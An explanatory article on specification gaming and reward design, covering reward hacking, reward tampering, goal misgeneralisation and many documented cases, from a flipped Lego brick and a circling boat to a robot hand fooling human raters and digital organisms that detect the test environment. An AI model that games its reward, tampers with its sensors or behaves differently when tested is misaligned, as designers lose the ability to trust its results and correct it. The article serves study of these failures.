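# Specification gaming and the problem of writing reward functions that match what designers want

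## What is specification gaming?

Specification gaming occurs when an artificial agent scores well on the measure its designers gave it but does not do what they wanted. For example, in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. While they were still designing the reward, they found that the arm sometimes flipped the brick over instead.

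*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, explains the flip. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. That face is one block's height above the table when the red block sits on a blue block of the same size, and about the same height when the red block lies upside down on the table. The two positions therefore earn about the same reward, and turning a block over is much easier than lifting it, lining it up and letting go.

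Popov and colleagues describe the error a little differently. They rewarded the arm for partial progress as well as for the finished stack, and the reward for grasping used the wrong reference point on the brick. In both accounts, the learning algorithm worked and the reward formula was wrong. Their final agents stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

### The basic vocabulary

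The arm learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent is the system that acts, here the program that controls the arm. The environment is what the agent acts on: the simulated arm, the table and the two bricks. A state is the full condition of the environment at one moment, including the angle and speed of every joint and the position of each brick. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its action in each situation. Here it was a neural network that set the speeds of nine joints twenty times a second.

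A reward function is the formula or procedure that gives the agent a number for what it does or brings about. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) writes it as R(s, a), a function of the state s and the action a. Some reward functions depend on the state alone. A designer can therefore reward an agent for acting in a certain way, for getting the world into a certain condition, or for both.

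The agent's aim in training is to maximise the return, the sum of its rewards over a run. Later rewards often count for less, in which case the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. In the simplest version of the Lego task, each run lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and the agent received 1 in any state where the bricks were stacked and 0 in every other state. An agent that finished the stack at step 40 and then left it alone would collect about 110 before discounting. Nothing else about stacking enters the training signal. If some other behaviour produces the same numbers with less trouble, the training has no reason to prefer the stack.

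The intended goal is what the designer wants to happen, whether or not anyone has written it down. The performance measure is the external standard people use to judge the agent's success, such as the share of trials that end with one block on the other. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended goal, such as the height of the red block's bottom face. A reward function is one way to build a performance measure into training. It usually contains proxies because a computer can calculate a height more easily than it can recognise a properly built stack.

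### The definition and its two viewpoints

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They use "specification" broadly to include the reward function, the choice of training environment and any extra rewards that the designers add to speed up learning.

A fuller specification of the Lego task would require the red block's bottom face to be high, its top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top face of the blue block. All three conditions are obvious to anyone who has watched the arm flip a block, but a designer who hasn't seen this and imagines only upright blocks could easily leave out the second.

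Whether the flipped block is a failure depends on what the observer is trying to do. People who develop learning algorithms want to know whether an algorithm can find a way to a high score. Researchers use Atari video games to test this, and it does not matter to them whether the agent wins through a loophole. For them the flipped block is a good sign, since the algorithm found an easy solution to the problem as stated. But the robot is useless to someone who wants stacked blocks. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this failure to the task specification rather than to the algorithm. A better algorithm therefore would not fix the problem, and it may even find loopholes that a weaker one would have missed.

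### Unexpected solutions that people want

An agent can also surprise its designers by doing exactly what they hoped for. The standard example comes from AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. According to DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a history of the project, the program first learned from thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. In the second game against Lee, it made a move now known as Move 37. Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

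*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, reprints David Silver's recollections of a move AlphaGo made in Seoul, where he was with the DeepMind team. Go players learn to play a "shoulder hit" only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board. AlphaGo played one on the fifth, and some players thought the operator had placed the stone by mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and professionals now regard it as reasonable play.

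Move 37 and the flipped block came from the same kind of search for whatever earns the most reward, but they differ in how well the reward matched the goal. The rules of Go determine who has won, and DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win, so any legal way of winning was acceptable. If DeepMind had wanted a program that imitated professional players, the same move would have been an error.

Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the desirable ones from the undesirable. One case in between is Cicero, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Its developers set it up to send only messages that matched its plans. An expert player who worked on the project told Dharna and colleagues that Cicero sometimes stopped writing to a player it was about to disappoint, then often opened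 the next round by apologising for not having seen that player's message in time. This was effective play, but measuring Cicero's behaviour could not establish whether it was also a failure. That depends on whether the developers wanted an honest negotiator or only a successful one whose promises other players would believe.

### Incompetence and goal misgeneralisation

In specification gaming, an agent gets a high score without achieving the intended goal, so a designer who watches only the score will see nothing wrong. An agent that simply hasn't learned the task gets a low score. For example, when Popov and colleagues rewarded only the finished stack and started every run with both bricks on the table, the arm made no progress and its return stayed low, because random movements almost never produce a stack.

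Goal misgeneralisation is harder to tell apart from gaming. Here the reward function is right, but the agent learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from run to run. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, it was often accompanied by a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then substituted a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that one too and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe each penalty.

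The reward function had rewarded the agent only for reaching correct spheres, not for following the bot, but in training either behaviour would have earned the same reward. The agent had also kept its skill at steering around obstacles. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the agent must remain capable of the intended goal in the new situation while its behaviour fits some other goal, but it need not have any inner representation of a goal or any desire to pursue one. When they turned the same agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they class as a failure of capability. The distinction matters in practice because, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out, an agent with a more accurate model of its surroundings will make fewer incompetent mistakes, but if it is planning towards the wrong goal, it will pursue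 that goal more effectively.

Shah and colleagues distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation using three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they build into the training, and the revealed objective is what best describes the system's behaviour. Specification gaming comes from a gap between the ideal and design objectives, which many researchers call a failure of outer alignment. Goal misgeneralisation comes from a gap between the design and revealed objectives, a failure of inner alignment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can suffer from both.

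Researchers can easily apply the test in a simulated world. They put the agent in the new situation and calculate its reward, which will be high if the agent is gaming the measure and low if it has learned the wrong goal. When the reward comes from human judgement, the records needed for the test may be missing. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained on people's ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model saw few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may well have preferred the harmful answer. In that case the reward was wrong, and this is an example of specification gaming. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed,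 and Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

### Reward tampering and the term "reward hacking"

An agent may also get more reward by interfering with whatever produces it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward a designer intends from the reward the agent observes. The observed reward comes from a physical process that includes sensors, a program that calculates the reward, and sometimes people whose feedback trains that program. Reward tampering is improper influence on this process. The agent might alter the reward function itself or its inputs.

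In their running example, an agent pushes objects around a grid. At each step, it gains a point for every diamond in a goal area and loses a point for every rock there. An agent that rewrote the program so that rocks counted as diamonds would be tampering. The Lego arm left its reward formula unchanged and found an easy way to satisfy it, so it was not tampering.

Specification gaming and reward tampering call for different fixes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on rewards learned from human feedback, notes that a more accurate reward can in principle fix gaming. To prevent tampering, designers may instead need to secure the software, the hardware and the people who give the feedback. Researchers draw the boundary between the two problems differently. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from their definition of tampering, while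 Krakovna and colleagues list avoiding tampering among the challenges that a solution to specification gaming has to meet.

Many researchers call specification gaming "reward hacking", but that term has had several meanings. In an early and influential use, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, applied it to any clever, easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts the spirit of what the designer meant. They imagined an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it finds no messes. It might cover the messes with something opaque or switch off its own vision. Everitt and colleagues would call switching off its vision tampering, so this early usage covers both gaming and tampering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* explicitly uses "reward hacking" as the general term, with "reward gaming" and "reward tampering" as its two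 sources.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking mathematically, as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor results on the true reward. Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms and divide the cases by what needs fixing. In some cases the scoring rule is flawed, as with the Lego arm. In others the rule is reasonable, but the environment has a bug or an unstated limit that the agent gets past. They accept that these categories overlap, since the scoring rule and the environment together make up the task.

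Usage also varies on when the behaviour has to happen. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some researchers use "reward hacking" only for what a model does during reinforcement learning, while others use it for any exploitation of a scoring rule, even after training has ended. The paper defines specification gaming as an action that the developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on some evaluation. This definition is not limited to training, so a developer who finds no reward hacking in the narrow sense during training has not ruled out specification gaming by the finished model.

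## Why measure the state of the world and not the agent's behaviour?

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook, gives the best-known advice on choosing a measure. It tells designers to base the measure on what they want in the environment, not on how they think the agent should behave. The advice began as a footnote, which also mentioned one of its main difficulties.

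### The advice in successive editions

Russell and Norvig (1995), in the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, consider an agent that has to vacuum a dirty floor. They call the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift a "plausible" performance measure, but warn in a footnote that people who set performance measures often get what they ask for. A clever agent could score well by carrying dirt in from outside every morning and then vacuuming it up. The owner really wants to measure how clean the floor is.

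The third edition of *Intelligent Agents* (2010) puts the warning in the main text. Russell and Norvig still introduce the dirt measure, but now only to reject it. The agent no longer has to fetch dirt from outside to raise its score, because it can clean up the dirt already there, dump it all on the floor and clean it up again. They suggest awarding one point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. They conclude that designers should base the measure on "what one actually wants in the environment", and not on how they think the agent should behave.

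The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2020) keeps the example and changes the rule by three words. The designer should now start from "what one actually wants to be achieved in the environment". The advice is the same, but Russell and Norvig now connect it with consequentialism, the view that one should judge conduct by its consequences, and with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that the purpose we put into a machine had better be the one we really desire. They also admit that designers may put in the wrong purpose anyway, and suggest that some agents should therefore start out uncertain about the true measure.

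Universities still teach the rule. *Intelligent Agents and Environments*, lecture slides for a 2026 course at Drake University, contrasts two ways to score an agent. One gives a point for each square the agent cleans, and the other gives a point for each clean square at every time step and subtracts a point for each move.

### The vacuum cleaner with numbers

Russell and Norvig don't give scores for the dumping agent, but we can easily work them out. Suppose the floor has two squares, A and B, with one unit of dirt on each. The shift lasts 480 minutes and the agent takes one action a minute. It can suck up a unit of dirt, move to the other square, dump a unit of dirt where it stands, or do nothing. No new dirt appears by itself.

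An agent that cleans as intended sucks up the dirt on A, moves to B, sucks up the dirt there and does nothing for the remaining 477 minutes. It earns 2 points, one for each unit of dirt it sucks up. An agent that stays on A and alternates between sucking up dirt and dumping it earns 240 points. No other plan earns more, because the agent must dump every unit beyond the original two before it can suck it up.

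Now suppose the agent earns one point for each square that is clean at the end of each minute. The honest cleaner has one clean square after each of the first two minutes and two clean squares after each of the other 478, so it earns

1 + 1 + (478 × 2) = 958.

No plan can beat this either, since cleaning both squares takes at least three actions. The dumper keeps A clean for half the shift and never touches B, so it earns 240.

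| What the agent does | One point per unit sucked up | One point per clean square per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans both squares, then stops | 2 | 958 |
| Sucks and dumps on A for the whole shift | 240 | 240 |
| Cleans both squares, then keeps dumping and sucking on B | 240 | 719 |

An agent that cleans both squares before it starts dumping dirt leaves the floor much cleaner than one that always stays in square A, but a reward for each unit of dirt collected gives both agents the same score.

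Sucking up dirt is an event, which the agent can repeat for another point each time by dumping the dirt back out. The amount of dirt in the room limits an honest cleaner's score, but the dumper's score grows with the length of the shift. If the shift were twice as long, the honest cleaner would still earn 2 points and the dumper would earn 480. The other measure rewards the state of the floor, giving the agent a point for every minute that each square is clean. If the agent dirties a square, it forgoes a point for every minute the square stays dirty, and cleaning it again does not recover those points. The agent can earn at most two points a minute, and it can keep earning that much only by leaving both squares clean.

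The designer has to reward how long the state lasts, and can easily slip back into rewarding events. "One point whenever a dirty square becomes clean" rewards a change, though it sounds like a measure of the floor, and the dumper would again earn 240 points. Timing also matters, because a single inspection at the end of the shift would give full marks to any agent that had tidied up by then, whatever it had done earlier. Russell and Norvig similarly point out that measuring only the first hour would favour agents that start fast and then do little.

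Whether it does any harm to reward an agent for each unit of dirt it cleans up depends on what the agent can do. In the textbook's two-square world, the agent can only move left, move right and suck, and clean squares stay clean. It can earn at most 2 points, and only by cleaning the floor. If it can also dump dirt or bring more in, it can earn extra points by making messes and cleaning them up. A designer could penalize dumping, but would have to think of it first. Checking for such loopholes is easy when the agent has three actions, but a robot in a house can do far more things than anyone will list.

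The rule allows some rewards and penalties that depend on what the agent does. The textbook's simplest vacuum agent sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square, so once the floor is clean it goes back and forth for the rest of the shift. At one point per clean square per minute, it scores 958, the same as the agent that stops. If each move subtracts a point, as in the Drake slides, it scores 480 and the agent that stops scores 957. This penalty is for an action, but it is reasonable if moving uses electricity or makes noise, because the owner cares about those effects.

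### What to achieve and not how

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto similarly argue in their reinforcement learning textbook that a reward should specify what designers want the agent to achieve, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program should earn reward for winning, but not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because a program rewarded for captures might find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game as a result. A designer who knows that captures usually help can put this knowledge elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of the return from each position.

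The two rules usually agree. Sucking up dirt is a behaviour and only a means to a clean floor, so under both rules it should not be rewarded. But the rules can conflict. Sutton and Barto also describe an office robot that collects empty drink cans and earns one point for each can. Its designers want cans collected, so the reward specifies what to achieve. But it also rewards an event, so a robot that could tip out its bin could collect the same cans all day. Their robot cannot do this because it can only search, wait or recharge its battery. Winning at chess is an event too, but it ends the game, so the program cannot undo the win and earn the reward again.

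Sutton and Barto also allow the reward to depend partly on how the agent acts. For a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down, they suggest one point per object and a small penalty for jerky motion. Developers who use process reward go further by deliberately rewarding a language model for each step of its reasoning.

### Limits of the advice

The rule may require a designer to measure something difficult. Russell and Norvig concede in the 1995 footnote that determining how clean a floor is "is more difficult than just weighing the dirt cleaned up". In the example above, the designer can find the number of units sucked up by reading a counter on the machine once. Measuring how clean the floor is requires checking both squares in each of the 480 minutes, and the vacuum agent perceives only the square it is on. Russell and Norvig omit this concession from their later discussions of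 the rule, although the difficulty is an obvious reason for a designer to settle for counting dirt.

The rule also leaves open how to add up the states over time. Russell and Norvig point out in the third edition that two agents can achieve the same average cleanliness, one by doing a mediocre job all the time and the other by cleaning energetically but taking long breaks. On a two-square floor that keeps getting dirty, an agent that always has exactly one square clean earns 480 points in a shift. So does an agent that keeps both squares clean for four hours and lets both stay dirty for the other four. Someone expecting visitors at an unknown hour might prefer the first agent, while someone expecting them in the morning might prefer the second. Russell and Norvig compare this with the choice between an economy where everyone lives in moderate poverty and one where some live in plenty while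 others are very poor, and leave the question as an exercise. The designer has to decide which pattern is better before writing a formula to reward it.

People sometimes care about how an agent behaves, as well as the result. Russell and Norvig's goals for an automated taxi include reaching the right destination, obeying traffic laws, disturbing other drivers as little as possible and keeping passengers comfortable. Most of these goals concern how the taxi drives, so a measure based only on where the passenger ended up would leave them out. The rule is therefore best read as advice against rewarding behaviour merely because the designer expects it to produce the result, not as a reason to ignore behaviour that matters to people for its own sake.

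The third edition says that a performance measure should evaluate "environment states, not agent states", because an agent that judged its own success could reach a perfect score by deluding itself that it had done well. Russell and Norvig compare this with "sour grapes", as when people who fail to win a Nobel Prize decide that they never really wanted one. The fourth edition drops this passage from its discussion of performance measures, but later in the chapter it requires the standard of performance to be fixed and outside the agent, so that the agent cannot change it to suit its own behaviour.

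### When the observed reward is wrong

During training, even an outside standard reaches the agent as a number that a program calculates from observations, and the observations can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gave a mathematical account of this problem two years before the work on reward tampering described earlier.

In their model, each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), a number between 0 and 1 that reflects what the designers want. The agent receives only the observed reward

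R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)),

where the corruption function Cₛ describes how the reward changes on its way to the agent in that state. In an ordinary state it changes nothing. One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the shower, Cₛ turns every true reward into 1. The same notation can describe a badly chosen reward formula or an agent that hijacks its own reward signal, so the model covers specification gaming and reward tampering together.

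The vacuum cleaner could run into the same problem. Suppose a camera counts the clean squares, and the agent can cover the lens with a cloth in one minute, after which both squares register as clean. If it does this first, it collects two points a minute for the whole shift, or 960 points, while an agent that cleans the floor collects 958. The floor stays as dirty as it was in the morning. The designer has followed Russell and Norvig's rule and chosen the right state to measure, but the agent's reward depends on the camera's image of the floor.

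Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its regret, the amount of true reward it misses compared with an ideal agent that knows everything about the environment, including which rewards are corrupt. Their main negative result is a "No Free Lunch" theorem. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, then every policy π satisfies

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst possible policy.

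However well an agent learns, its worst case is at least half as bad as that of an agent designed to fail.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which the true reward of every state is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function is altered so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it acts the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to t, so behaviour that does well in one does badly in the other. In the household example, the robot cannot tell from its observations whether the shower reward is false and the cake reward genuine, or the other way round, so it cannot know whether to bake cakes instead.

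Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the true one. They therefore try assumptions much more favourable to the agent. The designers guarantee that the rewards in some states are correct, and at most q of the other, "risky" states are corrupt. The agent can reach every state and stay there indefinitely, and many of the risky states have a high true reward.

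Even then, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does badly in some environments. Its average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, this is 0.99, on a scale where the highest possible reward is 1. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. After exploring, it settles in the state that seems best on the evidence. But the same evidence also fits an environment where the true reward in that state is worthless, so the agent cannot rule that environment out.

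The preferred remedy is to give the agent more than one source of information about each state's reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if a corrupt state gives a falsely high reward, the agent has no other evidence to correct it. In decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent can also learn about a state while it is in other states. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

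The smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the states gives corrupt information. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also be 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the first is. In each state, a decoupled agent receives a report on the rewards of both. If both reports give 0 and 1, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

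More generally, the agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. With more than 2q observations, a majority vote gives the true reward because at most q of them are wrong. Once the agent has the true rewards, its average regret falls to zero over time. Everitt and colleagues think designers could meet these conditions by having people carefully evaluate situations while the agent is back in the laboratory, or by letting it learn from stories, which can describe almost any state. Learning from a supervisor's actions is a borderline case, because those actions mostly give information about nearby states.

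Designers cannot always supply such data, and for these cases the paper studies quantilisation, an idea it takes from earlier work by Jessica Taylor. The agent does not go to the state with the highest observed reward. It picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above some threshold. If there are many good states and few corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. Under the kinder assumptions, with the best choice of threshold, the average regret is at most

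1 − (1 − √(q/N))²,

where N is the number of states. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tried the method on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and between one and four "goal" tiles were worth 0.9 each. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. With four goal tiles, a standard algorithm called Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 had nearly the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77, though its results varied a great deal from run to run. Random choice helps much less when there are few good states to choose from. With only one goal tile, the same agent's true reward was 0.05, and lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised it to 0.38.

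The version of quantilisation that works when an agent cannot stay in one good state needs too much data and computation to be practical. The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that its actions do not change the corruption function, so it does not cover an agent that could learn new ways to interfere with its sensors.

Another limit of cross-checking is that it works only when a sensor fails in some places and not in others. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in the same consistent way. A badly chosen reward formula produces this kind of error. In the Lego task, a second camera would have confirmed the height of the red brick's bottom face, and the arm would still have earned its reward for turning the brick over.

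## What failures are on record, and would the advice have prevented them?

For a long time, researchers shared stories of specification gaming mostly by word of mouth, but since 2018 they have published three large collections. In some cases, designers rewarded an event that the agent could repeat, or left out part of the result they wanted. In others, they relied on a sensor or observer that the agent could mislead, or trained the agent in a faulty simulator. Russell and Norvig's advice to measure what one wants in the environment deals well with repeatable events. It helps much less with the other problems, and many of the designers had already followed it.

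### The three collections

The oldest collection comes from digital evolution, in which a program scores many candidate designs with a formula called a fitness function, which does the job of a reward function, and copies the best ones with small random changes. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and chose 32 as "greatest hits". Everyone behind a chosen story became a co-author, so most of the accounts are first-hand. A journal published the collection in 2020. Some of the stories describe designs that were better than anyone had expected, or that resembled features of living things, rather than gaming.

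Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind began a public list of specification gaming in April 2018 by merging several existing lists, and invited submissions through a form. Krakovna and colleagues report that the list started with 30 cases and had about 60 by April 2020. A copy on GitHub, misleadingly titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, contains 69, the newest from 2023. Krakovna has since added cases involving later language models. Most entries give the intended goal, the behaviour and the flawed measure in a line each. The list is meant for clear hacks and leaves out solutions that are merely poor.

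In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published a sequel to the collection on digital evolution, covering the rest of machine learning. They asked for stories on social media and through their own networks, and approached researchers who had told them a good one before. The sequel contains 26 accounts of work by more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, and ten come from interviews, papers and blog posts.

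The three totals can't be added because several famous cases appear in more than one collection. The collections also share contributors, since Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both the 2018 and 2026 collections and Krakovna co-authored the 2026 one.

### Rewards for events that can be repeated

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people who play it try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

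The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets over and over, timing its movement to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for progress that helps an agent learn. But the points came with the game, not from OpenAI, and human players want to win the race anyway. In the lagoon, the agent could earn points from the same targets repeatedly, like a vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt and collects it again, except that the game replaced the targets itself. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles if the layout had been slightly different or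 had no lagoon. Nobody could have found the flaw by reading the reward formula alone.

Measuring the desired state would have removed the incentive to circle. Suppose each run lasts a fixed time and the agent earns a point for every second after its boat crosses the finish line. The agent would then earn more by finishing sooner and gain no points for hitting targets.

A similar failure occurred in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test in which small armies fight and a separate agent controls each unit. Its designers rewarded the agents for damage, measured as any loss of an enemy's hit points or shield points. The Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents spared Protoss units they could have destroyed, let the shields recover and then attacked again.

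A simple example shows how much this could pay. Suppose an enemy has 50 shield points and 100 hit points. Agents that destroy it at once earn 150 points. Agents that strip its shield ten times before they destroy it earn

(10 × 50) + 100 = 600.

The designers patched the exploit. One way to do this is to subtract a point for every shield point the enemy regains. In the example, the shield recovers nine times, so the agents would lose 450 of their 600 points, leaving 150, the same as for a quick kill. The total would then depend on the enemy's state, not on how many times the agents had hit it.

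NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, shows why designers reward such events. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface, which is called Ascension. A program can easily detect Ascension, but agents achieve it so rarely that they can't learn from a reward for it alone. Researchers therefore often train agents on the game score, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Dharna and colleagues report that many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters there.

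The advice would have stopped the camping, but the agents would probably have made no progress, just as the Lego arm made none when only the finished stack earned reward. A designer could compromise by rewarding the agent once for each new level it reaches. Camping would then earn no reward, though an agent might rush down to levels where it could not survive.

### Incomplete descriptions of the result

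In the Lego task, the designers measured a state that was only part of what they wanted. Several other designers made the same kind of mistake after following Russell and Norvig's advice. *Goal Misgeneralisation* describes a simulated robot that had to flip pancakes. Its reward depended on how long the pancake stayed off the ground, which is a state measured over time, as the textbook recommends. The robot learned to throw the pancake as high as it could.

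Peter Krcah's attempts to evolve jumping creatures show that fixing one flaw in a scoring rule can leave another. Lehman and colleagues report that he first scored each simulated creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. Some produced a tall, motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start.

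Krcah then scored each creature by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw that each was a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and somersaulted, which swung the foot up into the air without a jump.

Krcah might instead have rewarded the rise of the centre of gravity above its starting height. The tower and the falling pole would then have scored nothing, but a creature that began folded up and then stood would have scored well without leaving the ground. "Jumping" involves several conditions that people take for granted, and each of these formulas leaves out at least one.

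GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, and its fitness function counts how many tests the changed program passes. In an evaluation at MIT Lincoln Labs, the faulty program was supposed to sort lists of numbers, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

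A designer can fully specify sorting by requiring the output to be in order and to contain exactly the numbers in the input. Few goals are so easy to specify. Lehman and colleagues also describe an optical system that beat two earlier designs by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody thought to forbid this, probably because anyone who designs lenses knows it is absurd.

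In these cases the designers needed to describe the desired state more fully, and the advice to measure a state does not help them find the conditions they have forgotten. In one famous case the advice may even have been misleading. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop legs or move like snakes, but they grew tall and rigid and fell over, moving fast for long enough to score well. Some somersaulted to travel further.

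Sims had measured a result, but he wanted a particular way of producing it. He fixed this by giving each creature time to fall before he measured its speed, so height no longer helped and he did not have to specify how a creature should walk. He could have changed the score to reward leg movements, but that is the kind of measure Russell and Norvig warn against.

### Limited sensors and observers

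A designer may also choose the right state to reward but measure only part of it. In 2018 a hobbyist posting as Custard Smingleigh reported connecting a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The hobbyist wanted it to move around without hitting things, so the training rewarded speed and penalized hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers at the back.

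The hobbyist wanted the robot to touch nothing, which is a condition of the environment, but its bumpers detected collisions on only one side. Russell and Norvig's advice is right about what to measure here, but following it would still require a sensor that the robot lacked. A second bumper would solve this problem, as would a penalty for reversing, although the penalty would also punish the robot for backing out of a corner.

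Human evaluators can also miss things. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects without writing a reward formula. They showed a person two short video clips at a time, asked which came closer to the goal, and used the answers to work out a reward. Because the person saw the scene from a single viewpoint, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. The evaluators were already trying to judge the outcome the researchers wanted, so better advice about what to measure would not have helped.

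The advice would have been more useful to Peter Whidden, who trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. He wanted it to explore, so he stored shrunken copies of the screens it had seen and rewarded it whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. The agent soon went outdoors, but then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water, flowers and people walking about kept producing new combinations on the screen. Whidden raised the difference required for a reward, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

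Whidden wanted the agent to find new places, but the reward was for new pictures. Counting the different map squares the agent visited would have measured exploration more directly, and moving flowers would not have changed the count. With the robot hand, by contrast, the researchers could at best improve the view.

A later NetHack agent found a stranger mismatch between a state and how it appears. Its task was to find the Oracle, a character found between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. To encourage exploration, the researchers had added a second reward based on a language model's judgements of what looked like progress. The agent succeeded 40% of the time, on a task where earlier methods had often failed.

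The researchers found that the agent never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the character hallucinate. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees every monster change into another at random, and eventually one looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success looked for the Oracle's symbol next to the character, so a hallucinated Oracle counted as a real one. Standing next to the Oracle was the right state to reward, but the program should have checked the game's internal record of which monster was there instead of what the character saw.

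An observer may also see behaviour only during a test. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, and wanted to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Lehman and colleagues explain that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop reproducing. They passed the test and then reproduced quickly in the main environment.

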